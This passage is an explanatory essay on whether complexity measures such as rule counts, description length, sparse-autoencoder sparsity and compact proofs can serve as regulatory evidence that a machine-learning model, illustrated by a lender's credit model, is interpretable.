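# Can complexity measures serve as regulatory evidence that an AI model is interpretable?

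## What an interpretability proxy is and who would rely on one

Machine-learning models help banks decide who gets a loan and employers decide whose application to read. Regulators often want a person to be able to understand how such a model reaches its outputs. Testing this is slow and costly because it requires people, so developers often report a count instead: how many rules the model has, how deep its decision tree goes, or how many inputs affect its output. Each of these is a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the one that matters because it is cheaper or easier to measure. Proxies like these, which are based on the form of a model or an explanation, are called complexity measures.

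Suppose a lender tells its supervisor that its credit model is interpretable because it has only twelve one-line rules, such as "refuse if the applicant missed two payments in the past year". The supervisor can quickly count the rules and confirm that the model is short. Whether a short model is understandable depends on what its rules contain, who reads them, and what that reader then has to decide.

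### Interpretability, explainability and forward simulation

Interpretability is the extent to which a given person can understand how a model produces its outputs. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines it as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", but does not specify which human. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (Corrêa de Araújo, de Almeida Maia and Pedrini, 2025) summarises work by Zhou and Danks, who argue that a model is interpretable only for a particular group, whether engineers, users or the people its decisions affect, and that these groups want different things from it.

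Regulators tend to say "explainability", often to mean the same thing as interpretability. In *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), the international standards bodies ISO and IEC define it broadly as whatever property of an AI system "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". Financial authorities have not settled on one meaning. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) report that US agencies mean how a system uses inputs to produce outputs, while Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority means how far someone can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model gave an output and "interpretability" for its inner workings, and note that the US standards institute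 NIST reverses the two meanings.

The lender's number is stronger evidence under some definitions of interpretability than others. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) treats interpretability as a property of a model's structure and likens it to description length, the number of bits needed to write the model down. A count of rules is close to direct evidence under that definition but only indirect evidence under the ISO wording, because nobody has yet shown that any audience comprehends the model.

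Forward simulation supplies the missing step. The tester gives a person the explanation (or the model itself, if it is short enough to read) together with a new input, and the person has to predict what the model will output. Whether the model is right does not matter: a supervisor who correctly predicts that the lender's model will refuse a perfectly good borrower has passed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) scores an explanation by the improvement it brings:

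P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

The subtraction matters because a person can score well without the rules. If the lender approves 80% of applicants, someone who has never seen the rules can score 80% by answering "approve" every time, so a score of 85% with the rules is a gain of only five points. Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe a counterfactual version, in which the person has to say what would need to change for the model to give a different output. This is closer to what a refused applicant wants to know.

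### What the number twelve measures

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) uses "simulatability" for a strict kind of transparency, in which a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Lipton points out that size can mean either the size of the whole model or the amount of computation behind one prediction. The two can differ greatly in a decision tree. A balanced tree with ten levels of yes/no questions contains 1,023 questions, but the decision on any one loan applicant uses only ten. A loan officer explaining a single refusal therefore has ten questions to read, while a validator looking for a discriminatory branch has to check all 1,023.

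A count of twelve rules is ambiguous in the same way. If the model checks them in order and stops at the first that fits, a decision can depend on anywhere from one rule to all twelve, since explaining a decision under rule nine also requires explaining why rules one to eight did not apply. If every rule adds or subtracts points, each decision depends on all twelve.

The contents of the rules matter as much as their number. Lipton calls this decomposability, meaning that each input, parameter and calculation should make intuitive sense on its own. "Refuse if the stability index is below 0.4" is one rule, but the stability index may be the output of another model with two hundred inputs. The lender has then moved complexity into a model that the rule count leaves out. A model with plain inputs can still be hard to interpret. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination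 may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

Lipton concludes that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable. A long enough rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. What counts as "reasonable time" is also subjective. Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition confine the disagreement to several orders of magnitude, but that range still leaves a regulator considerable discretion.

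The supervisory literature has not fully absorbed this conclusion. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list decision trees among the "inherently interpretable" models. They also repeat a claim from Candelon and colleagues, based on cognitive load theory, that people can understand only up to about seven rules or nodes. These two statements are hard to reconcile, since a full tree only three questions deep already has seven decision nodes. The lender would also clearly fail a seven-rule limit. But a supervisor could not defend that limit, because the figure is third-hand and is not tied to a particular reader or task.

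### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim classify ways of testing interpretability by how much they involve people. In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher picks a formal definition of interpretability, such as sparsity (how few features or weights a model uses), and computes it without human participants. In human-grounded evaluation, people, usually laypeople, do a simplified task. In application-grounded evaluation, the real users do the real task, or something near it, and the researcher checks whether they do it better, ideally compared with how well they do when given an explanation written by another person.

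In the lender's case, the count of twelve is a functionally-grounded test. In a human-grounded test, members of the public would predict the model's decisions on invented applicants. In an application-grounded test, the bank's own validators might try to find errors planted in the model.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a formal proxy most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of model, or the kind of simplicity, that the proxy measures. They allow exceptions where a method is immature or an experiment on people would be unethical. A researcher who shows that a new method yields sparser models is therefore assuming that someone else has shown that sparser models are better for people.

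Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, show how easy it is to make that assumption. They count non-zero coefficients in linear models and nodes in trees, and sensibly decline to compare the two. But they also describe the counts as bounds on the cognitive effort of understanding a model. That is a claim about people, yet they use counts because human evaluation is subjective and hard to standardise.

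Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesize that domain experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know over a smaller, more opaque one. If so, the right number of rules for a credit specialist differs from the right number for a customer.

### Who reads the evidence

At least four people might read the lender's claim: the validator who tests the model before the bank uses it, the supervisor, the loan officer who uses its outputs, and the applicant. Jung and Bracke (2019), then at the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), fitted a machine-learning model of mortgage default to data on 6 million UK mortgages and found that no single kind of explanation was enough. A customer asks what in their own case led to the interest rate they were offered. A manager asks what drives the model's outputs in general and how it differs from the simpler model it replaces.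 A manager or regulator may also ask how the model works and how it will behave under new conditions.

Jung and Bracke rate that last question the hardest to answer. One can extend a linear model's line to an interest rate of 10%, but their machine-learning model had no such line. With a short rule list, anyone can read off what the twelve rules do at 10%, whether or not the result is sensible, and that counts in the lender's favour with a validator or supervisor.

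An interpretability proxy is much less useful to the applicant. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a case in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the decision and how the company used them, and that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* interprets the ruling to mean that even a detailed step-by-step account of the procedure falls short, because the customer needs the information to contest the decision. A model with twelve short rules makes such an explanation easier to write, but someone still has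 to write it.

The EU's AI Act divides its duties along similar lines. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) drafts two statements from the same technical findings, one for the person overseeing the system and one for the person affected by it, because the Act gives them different entitlements. A loan officer also has limited time, which Doshi-Velez and Kim count among the factors that change what makes a good explanation. *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’*, an article from the FCA, a UK regulator, settles for "sufficient interpretability" and adds that what suffices may depend heavily on the use case and on who is asking.

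### What the evidence is for

A number can simply support a claim. The lender puts "twelve rules" in its validation file beside accuracy tests and documentation, and a reviewer gives it whatever weight it seems to deserve. US bank supervisors leave room for this. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which two other agencies issued jointly, mentions "interpretability measures" as one option where a review of a model's theory is less practical. (The lender might not need the option. The guidance leaves deterministic rule-based processes out of its definition of a "model" if no statistical, economic or financial theory underpins them, so twelve rules that a credit officer wrote from experience may fall outside it, while twelve that an algorithm fitted to past loans probably fall inside.)

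A complexity measure has to meet a higher standard when it is used as a threshold, because under a limit of twelve rules, for example, a thirteenth changes the outcome. Mahale proposes a threshold for a different quantity, the stability of an explanation. Let π* be the share of defensible analyses that reach the most common conclusion. A developer may file the explanation, at tolerance α, only if π* ≥ 1 − α. With α at 0.20, at least four in five analyses have to agree; in Mahale's test, 41% did. The formula is easy to apply, but someone still has to choose α and defend the choice. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues doubt that explainability is a yes-or-no matter, and say that the acceptable level depends on the context and the assessor.

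A proxy has the most legal weight when meeting it creates a presumption of compliance. Under EU law, a company that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard cited in the Official Journal) is presumed to comply with the law behind that standard. If such a standard accepted "at most twelve rules" as proof of interpretability, the lender would only have to show that its model met the limit, and an authority that disagreed would have to show why the count was misleading. A proxy that is good enough to support a claim of interpretability may be far too weak to justify this presumption.

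### The model or an explanation of it

So far, the lender's twelve rules have been the model itself. The lender could instead use a large neural network and fit twelve rules that imitate it. The count of twelve would then describe the imitation, not the network. If the rules agree with the network on 90% of applicants, the other 10% receive decisions that the rules would not give. Lipton distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which comes afterwards and may not reveal how the model works.

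A complexity measure of an added explanation needs to be paired with a measure of faithfulness, which is how closely the explanation matches what the model computes. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that widely used explanation methods can misrepresent a model's decision, and that a small change in the input can produce a drastically different explanation. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) notes that researchers often gauge understandability for non-experts by plausibility, meaning whether an explanation seems coherent to common sense. A short, false explanation that sounds sensible would do well on that test, and Lipton cautions that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy people may produce such explanations, deliberately or not.

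### Four links from a count to a legal conclusion

Getting from "twelve rules" to "this model meets the legal requirement" takes four steps, and the argument fails if any one of them does.

A complexity measure is trivial to compute correctly for twelve printed rules, but not for a neural network. Mahale searched GPT-2 small, an early language model, for the "circuit" that carries out one simple language task, using thousands of combinations of settings from published implementations. Of the 7,561 combinations that gave a usable result, about 38% put the circuit in the smallest size class and about 49% in the largest. The size cut-off was one of the settings, but it accounted for only about 4% of the variation in circuit size. Most of the variation came from how the analyst disabled parts of the network and which altered inputs were used. This is one small model on one task, but it shows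 that whether an explanation counts as sparse can depend on the analyst's settings.

The number also has to track how well people understand the model. Two lenders could have equally accurate models with twelve rules each, one using missed payments and income and the other using stability indices. Only the first would be readable, but rule count and accuracy would not distinguish them. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the general point that when two accounts agree on all the evidence but differ on the question at issue, no procedure that uses only that evidence can be sure of picking the right one. An institution then has to justify an extra assumption or collect new evidence, which here means testing whether people understand the model.

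Understanding, in turn, has to serve the purpose of the law. Lipton describes a pneumonia model by Caruana and colleagues that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A doctor could pass every forward-simulation test on this model and then give asthmatic patients less care on its advice. If the law is meant to have validators catch such errors, the evidence has to show that validators do catch them.

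Finally, a proxy has to remain a reliable sign of interpretability when people try to improve their score on it. A lender limited to twelve rules can merge pairs of rules into longer ones, or combine half its inputs into an index, without making the model easier to read. Lipton notes a similar problem in credit scoring, where borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits without becoming any better able to repay. Scores for explanations can also be manipulated. Hsia and colleagues, whom Mahale cites, showed that a developer can inflate two such scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, without changing the model's predictions or the explanations themselves.

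## How complexity measures are defined, from rule counts to description length

A lender that merges its rules in pairs lowers its count of rules but not its count of conditions. A model's measured complexity therefore depends on what the measure counts, and researchers count many different things.

### Rules, conditions, nodes and coefficients

The usual measures of complexity are the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model, the depth or number of nodes of a decision tree, and the number of rules or conditions in a rule set. For example, "missed two payments and rents" has two conditions. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) calls size-based estimates like these a rough approximation. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), the literature often treats complexity and a lack of interpretability as the same thing.

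Rule counts alone come in several versions. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) lists the ones that Lakkaraju and colleagues used for nested rules ("among applicants over 50, if ..."). They counted the rules, the widest rule, all conditions including repeats, and the features that turn up in both the outer and the inner part of a rule. *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms* (2020) adopts the sum of all rule lengths under the name "interpretability index", and then warns readers not to confuse the index with interpretability. (A different name would have made the warning unnecessary.)

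These counts can rank the same two models in opposite orders. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) compares programs that learn rules from data, using 31 datasets. On the "backnote" dataset, which has 1,372 rows, the older program RIPPER produced 6.4 rules on average, with 22.3 conditions in total. The paper's own program, TURS, produced 7 rules with 16.2 conditions. The two separated the classes about equally well, scoring 0.982 and 0.983 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A supervisor would therefore favour RIPPER if limiting the number of rules but TURS if limiting conditions, and their predictive performance is too similar to decide between them.

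RIPPER's rules are also ordered, so a reader has to keep the earlier ones in mind. For ordered lists, *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* suggests that the average number of conditions a case passes through may be a more accurate measure than the total. That average is more useful to a loan officer than to a validator. If the first of fifty one-condition rules settles 90% of applicants and the other forty-nine share the rest equally, the average is only 3.5 conditions, but the validator still has to check all fifty rules.

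A model's measured complexity also depends on how the developer prints it. On the same "backnote" data, the tree-learning program CART produced trees with 23.4 end points on average. If each path from the top of the tree to an end point is written as a separate rule, the rules contain about 117 conditions in total. Drawn as a tree, the same model has only about 22, because the paths share their upper conditions. A yes/no tree always has one fewer condition than it has end points.

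None of these counts can show whether a tree with 22 questions is simpler than a linear model with 22 coefficients. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) tries to compare different types of model using "decision complexity", the minimum number of parameters a classifier needs to make a prediction on a new case. This is the number of nodes for a tree, the total number of nodes across all trees for a forest, and the number of features for some linear methods. For a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies each applicant by looking up similar past ones, it is the size of the training data. Every model gets a single number, but one unit may be a yes/no question about missed payments in one model and the complete record of a past borrower in another.

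### Two-part description length

Bits give a way to compare a question with a coefficient or a record. The minimum description length principle, which *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (2021) credits to Rissanen (1978), treats a model as part of a message. Suppose that two colleagues at a bank both hold the details of 1,000 past borrowers, but only one of them knows who repaid. That colleague could send the answers one at a time, for 1,000 bits. The alternative is to send a model that predicts repayment, followed by corrections for the borrowers it gets wrong. The message then has length

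L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits it takes to write down the model M, and L(D | M) is the number it takes to correct the model's predictions until they match the data D. The principle is to prefer the model with the smallest total. *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists* (2019) uses this arrangement for rule lists: both sides already have the inputs, so only the outcomes need encoding.

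To price the corrections, one needs a link between probability and code length. A code can't give every message a short codeword, so an efficient one gives short codewords to common events and long ones to rare events, and spends −log₂ p bits on an event of probability p. If a model is wrong on a share e of cases, each error costs −log₂ e bits and each correct prediction costs −log₂(1 − e). Over n cases this adds up to

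L(D | M) ≈ n × H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

H(e) is called the binary entropy of the error rate. (The receiver also has to learn e itself, which adds a few bits for any model. The example below ignores them.)

Suppose a lender's models use ten yes/no features. Naming one of the ten takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, and saying whether the answer must be yes or no takes one more, so each condition takes 4.32 bits. Each outcome, approve or refuse, takes 1 bit. Model A has two rules with one condition each, plus a default outcome for everyone else, and is wrong on 10% of cases. Model B has twelve rules with three conditions each, plus a default, and is wrong on 7%.

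L(A) = 2 × (4.32 + 1) + 1 ≈ 11.6 bits

L(B) = 12 × (3 × 4.32 + 1) + 1 ≈ 168.6 bits

The corrections cost 0.469 bits per case for A and 0.366 for B.

| Cases | Model A: rules + corrections | Model B: rules + corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.6 + 469.0 = 480.6 bits | 168.6 + 365.9 = 534.5 bits |
| 10,000 | 11.6 + 4,690.0 = 4,701.6 bits | 168.6 + 3,659.2 = 3,827.8 bits |

A has the shorter total with 1,000 cases, and B does with 10,000. The totals are equal at about 1,523 cases, where B's saving of 0.103 bits per case offsets its extra 157 bits of rules.

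But neither model became easier to read between the two rows of the table. A still has two conditions and B still has thirty-six. With the extra data, B's predictive gains justified the length of its rules, but only L(M) bears on readability. L(M)'s share of the total shrinks as the data grow, from 32% for B at 1,000 cases to 4% at 10,000.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, describe the same effect in terms of probability. They search for formulas that fit data, and show that the formula with the shortest total description is also the most probable one, if L(M) represents how plausible the formula was before seeing the data. That prior plausibility stays fixed as evidence from the data accumulates, so it eventually stops mattering. This is useful for finding the true formula, but it means that a developer who reports a total of 3,828 bits to a supervisor has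 reported mostly the error rate, and needs to give L(M) separately.

Some versions of the principle make that separation difficult. Statisticians call the two-part code "crude" and, where they can compute it, prefer a "refined" one-part code, which uses a single code for a whole class of models and has stronger guarantees. *Seqret* (2025), which learns rules from sequences of events, uses a two-part code because its users want to see the rules. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* combines the two approaches. It encodes the conditions of each rule explicitly, but includes the code length of the rules' probabilities in that of the data. For a rule such as "if the applicant missed two payments, 34% default", L(M) therefore covers the condition but not the 34%.

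### How the vocabulary of the code changes L(M)

The example used a deliberately simple code. It left out the bits needed to state how many rules there are and how many conditions each one has, without which the receiver couldn't tell where one rule stops and the next begins. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* includes both. It also shortens the description by naming a rule's features as a group and by subtracting log₂(K!) bits for K rules, since their order carries no information. With that code for the rules, and still one bit per outcome, model A takes 19.8 bits and model B takes 150.7. Model B now has the shorter total description above about 1,270 cases. A lender with 1,400 past loans would therefore choose A under the simple code and B under the fuller one, though both codes are reasonable.

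Description length also depends on how many features are available. If the lender's database has 200 yes/no features instead of ten, naming one takes 7.64 bits. Model B's description is then 324 bits long under the simple code, nearly double its length with ten features, even if its rules are the same.

The code's vocabulary has a much larger effect on description length. For example, a clerk can apply the artificial policy "refuse if an odd number of the ten answers is yes" by counting. The code in the example cannot express "odd number of", so it needs a separate rule, with ten conditions, for each of the 512 combinations with an odd number of yeses. Together, these rules take about 22,600 bits. Adding "odd number of yeses" to the vocabulary as an eleventh feature shortens the description to about 6.5 bits.

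There is a classic result that seems to rescue description length from this problem. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Gambhir and colleagues have this in mind when they liken interpretability to description length. The length depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal languages U and V (languages in which one can write any program at all), there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

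|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in U. Putting it in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program for x, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. Swapping U and V gives the reverse bound. The constant c doesn't depend on x, so the choice of language hardly matters for a very large object.

The choice of language matters a great deal for small models. Models A and B differ by 157 bits, less than twenty characters of ordinary text, and few interpreters are that short. Choosing the right language can even produce either ranking. Someone could change any universal language so that the program "0" prints model B, while a program that starts with "1" runs as it would have before without its first digit. The new language is still universal and satisfies the theorem, but model B now has a complexity of one bit, and the complexity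 of every other model rises by one bit.

The theorem also doesn't cover the codes people use for rules. A language of if-then conditions isn't universal and has no way to define a new condition such as "odd number of", so no constant limits gaps like the one between 22,600 bits and 6.5. Nor can anyone compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so *Seqret* presents minimum description length as its computable version. The researcher fixes a class of models and a code, which makes the length computable, but the theorem no longer applies.

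Even as a definition, description length matches interpretability only loosely. Gambhir and colleagues regard Newton's law of gravity as equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ or 1, but a code that writes out the constant would need more bits for the first value.

### Sparse autoencoders: describing a network's activity

A large neural network has no rules to count, and the length of a full list of its weights is not a useful measure. Researchers instead look for a short description of what happens inside the network on a given input. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to represent the first one's internal activity as a combination of a few active "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers then try to label the features, for example as "legal text" or "French". The usual score is sparsity, which is better when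 fewer features are active at a time.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that description length is the better target. To transmit the network's activity at one token (a word or part of a word), one has to say which features are active and how strongly. If L₀ features are active out of a dictionary of D, and each strength takes B bits, this costs at most about

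L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits

One published SAE on GPT-2 has a dictionary of 25,000 features, with 65 active per token. At 7 bits for each active feature's strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the network's 768 raw activity values at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

The formula also shows the problem with optimising for sparsity alone. To keep the same accuracy with fewer active features, an SAE generally needs a bigger dictionary with more specialised entries. Sparsity doesn't account for the size of the dictionary, so the best possible score is one active feature at a time, with a separate entry for every pattern of activity that ever occurred. Such a dictionary is a lookup table and explains nothing. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its description length as 13,993 bits per token, but they seem to have multiplied B by log₂ D where their formula adds them. Adding them gives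 about 2,006 bits, which is still worse than 1,405 but much better than sending the raw activity.

So description length penalises the lookup table, but only weakly. Doubling the dictionary from 25,000 to 50,000 entries adds one bit per active feature. Using 62 active features instead of 65 would be enough to offset that increase, though someone would have 25,000 more features to label.

A more serious gap is that the 1,405 bits don't include the dictionary itself. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave it out because its length is fixed while the description of the activity grows with the data, which again makes L(M) negligible. The dictionary holds 25,000 × 768 numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. Over a billion tokens that is only 0.15 bits per token, but a person who wants to understand the features has to start with the dictionary.

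Description length does better than sparsity on "feature splitting", where a large dictionary breaks one useful feature into several narrow ones. Suppose 10% of tokens are in French text and, independently, 10% are in legal text. An SAE could have one feature for each, or it could have three features, for French legal text, other French text and other legal text. The split always scores better on sparsity because a token of French legal text then activates one feature instead of two, and here the average number active per token falls from 0.20 to 0.19. But the information needed to specify which features are active rises from 0.938 to 0.954 bits, so two features give the shorter description. If French and legal text nearly always occurred together, the three-way split would give the shorter description, and it would arguably be a sensible choice.

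Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the idea on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error. The SAE with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had features that looked like whole digits, and denser ones had features that looked like small fragments. The strokes seem the most natural parts, but that judgement comes from looking at pictures of digits and may not carry over to language models.

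They also require what they call independent additivity, which means that a person must be able to understand each feature on its own, so that the explanation of several features together is the sum of their explanations. They don't think shortness is enough, because by that standard alone a compressed computer file would count as an excellent explanation of its contents.

### Separating structure from meaning

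Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, turn this worry into part of the definition. They picture a network as a diagram of parts joined by wires. To explain it, one also needs a mapping from what each part does to terms that people understand. Call this mapping the glossary. Their compositional description length has two components:

- representation complexity, the bits needed to describe the wiring and each part;
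- interpretation complexity, the bits needed to describe the glossary.

They then prove an upper bound:

L(explanation) ≤ L(wiring) + sum of L(part) + L(glossary)

Anyone who has the parts and the wiring can rebuild the network's behaviour, and with the glossary they can translate that behaviour into the explanation. So the shortest description of the explanation can't be longer than the parts, wiring and glossary combined, plus a constant for the instructions. The proof requires that the label a part gets from its place in the diagram match the label its behaviour would get.

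An upper bound suits a developer who wants to show that something is simple, because a small upper bound guarantees that a short explanation exists. But the developer can't calculate the bound without including the length of the glossary. Gauderis and colleagues call this length subjective because it depends on the gap between the network's parts and the concepts a particular person already has. They note that researchers have explored it less than the length of the structural description.

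They illustrate the structural half with a small classifier of animals and colours, counting 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each part or wire. Describing it as one undivided block takes 2,096 bits. A version with separate but tangled paths for animals and colours takes 1,824, and one with cleanly separated paths takes 1,744. Which version is shortest depends on the constants, although they say the constants matter less than the direction of the inequality. The undivided block has three parts and wires in total, and the clean version has nine. If each needed 80 bits instead of 16, the block would be the shortest, at 2,288 bits against 2,320 for the clean version.

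According to Gauderis and colleagues, a shorter structure guarantees a better explanation if the structure shrinks by at least as much as the glossary grows. They add that this always holds if the code gives shorter lengths to exactly those models that are easier to interpret. That is true, but a regulator would be asking the developer to prove that the code does this. They are open about this. Their hope rests on a conjecture, "explanatory optimism", that most of the important behaviour of a capable system is understandable to people, and they point out that their theorems don't assume it.

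### Which description should be short?

SAEs describe the activity that a network's computations produce. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead describe the network's parameters, the learned numbers that carry out those computations. They split the weight matrices of a small language model (67 million parameters) into simple pieces, each the product of two lists of numbers. They trained the pieces so that they add up to the original weights and the model needs only a few of them on any given input. A short list of pieces then describes what the model does on that input.

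They acknowledge that the list of parameters may be the wrong thing to shorten, because people want to understand the computation, meaning the whole chain of nonlinear steps from input to output. They call a short list of parameters "merely a proxy measure" for a short account of that chain. A piece can be simple as a block of numbers while its output interacts in complicated ways with the outputs of other pieces. They conclude that the field has no principled, general measure of how simple a piece is as a computation.

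Bushnaq and colleagues also show that a short description can be uninformative. Someone could invent a separate piece for every input in the training data, built to give the right output on that input and switched off on all others. Each input would then need only one piece, the best possible score, but the pieces would reveal nothing about the model. This is the lookup table from the SAE example in another form. To rule it out, they require that removing the supposedly unneeded pieces, fully or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged. During training, an adversary searches for the removals that change the output most.

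The requirement holds only under limited adversarial search. After about 20 steps of search, the model's predictions had shifted by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence, where 0 means no change. After 320 steps, they had shifted by 40.2, so some combinations of "unneeded" pieces strongly affect the predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary can exploit random noise in parts of the network that rarely matter, and a description that covered every such case would be long. They suggest requiring only as much robustness as the intended use needs. The length of such a description is of little use to a regulator unless the developer also reports how thoroughly the description was tested against adversarial search.

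### Proof length

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures understanding by what it lets a person prove. Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it performs well without trying every input.

They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, which the networks did with 99.9% accuracy. By studying the weights, they found that the network does this by paying much more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever it attends to. They then wrote 102 strategies for proving a lower bound on accuracy. Each strategy calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the network's weights, and the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in that calculation.

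A brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs, which takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and gives the exact accuracy. A proof that uses some knowledge of the network's structure takes about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer, and guarantees 95.3% accuracy. Proofs that use the whole explanation can take as few as about 2²¹ operations, but the best guarantee among the main examples at that length is 70.2%. Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer aspects of the network's behaviour unexplained, which Gross and colleagues call a suggestive correlation.

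A proof's length is informative only alongside the accuracy it guarantees, because the shortest proof guarantees only an accuracy of at least zero. Proofs of about the same length can also give very different guarantees. Without one algebraic trick, for example, the 70.2% guarantee drops to 34.9%. Part of the difference comes from faithfulness, since guarantees at the same length were tighter where the simplified account matched the network more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) builds on this and proposes judging any account of a network's mechanism by both proof length and tightness of the guarantee, so that a good explanation allows a shorter proof, a tighter guarantee, or both.

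This is the most demanding of the measures for neural networks, because a plausible but false explanation can't produce a tight guarantee. It is also the furthest from practical use. Real networks contain small irregularities that look like noise, and a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. In one example from the slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), errors compounded through a few multiplied matrices until the upper bound on a quantity of about 1.8 was 97. Larger networks have many more layers for errors to compound through.

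Better mathematics also wouldn't ensure that a supervisor understands the network. The researchers who write a compact proof have that understanding, but a supervisor could have a computer check the proof and be justifiably sure of the network's accuracy on the stated inputs without learning anything about how the network works.

### One unit for every model, and no place for the reader

Description length has two advantages over counts. First, it measures all models in the same unit. Consider a linear model that uses five of the lender's ten features. Specifying which five takes 8 bits, and the six numbers in the model (five coefficients and a constant) take 8 bits each, for a total of 56 bits. This places it between model A at 12 bits and model B at 169, a ranking that comparing coefficients with rules could not give. Second, description length makes the trade-off with accuracy explicit.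 Error and complexity are both in bits, so no one has to choose a weight. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo contrast this with the usual practice in their field, where the researcher picks a measure of error and a measure of complexity, then judges by eye how to balance them.

The choices remain. If the linear model's numbers are stored at 32 bits each instead of 8, the model takes 200 bits to describe, more than model B, although a person reading the formula to two decimal places would see no difference. But the choices are now in the code, where others can inspect them. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo call their own code's preferences among formulas arbitrary in a sense, but explicit and transparent. If a standards body fixed the code in advance, developers could no longer pick whichever one made their model look simpler.

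What no standard code contains is the reader. Replace the names of the lender's ten features with X1 to X10 and throw away the key. Model A still costs 11.6 bits, and now nobody can understand it. Gambhir and colleagues accept this consequence, and give the link to knowledge of the subject a separate name, explainability. A regulator who wants people to understand a model needs both. (Whether people even understand shorter models better is a question for experiments, and *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes the results as limited and conflicting.)

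Description length also doesn't account for the effort of understanding a model. A formula that fits on one line may take an hour to work through by hand. Gauderis and colleagues note that the measure assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, which is a poor model of a person.

In principle, a code could account for what readers know by giving short codewords to ideas they already have. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo do something close to this by basing the code length of each mathematical operation on how often it appears in a collection of published formulas, so common operations tend to get shorter codes than rare ones. Those lengths may be a fair stand-in for what a physicist finds familiar. A credit specialist and a loan applicant would need two different codes, however, and writing them would require testing people to find out what each group understands. The proxy was supposed to avoid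 the expense of such testing.

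## Tests of proxies on models, without human subjects

Researchers can learn something about a proxy without human subjects. They can build a model whose workings they already know and check whether the proxy reflects them. They can check whether two proxies for the same thing rank models in the same order. They can also compute the proxy on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and check whether the score is lower than for a trained network.

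Such tests are better at ruling out a proxy than at confirming it. If a lender's interpretability score is as high for an untrained network with random weights as for its trained credit model, the supervisor can ignore the score. If the trained model scores higher, the score responds to some effect of training, but the supervisor still doesn't know whether a loan officer could understand the model.

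### An audit of nine scores for sparse autoencoders

Ideally, each feature of an SAE stands for one concept. A feature that mixes several is "polysemantic". Nobody has a list of the concepts inside a real language model, so researchers rely on indirect scores, which often disagree. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) proposes a way to choose between these scores.

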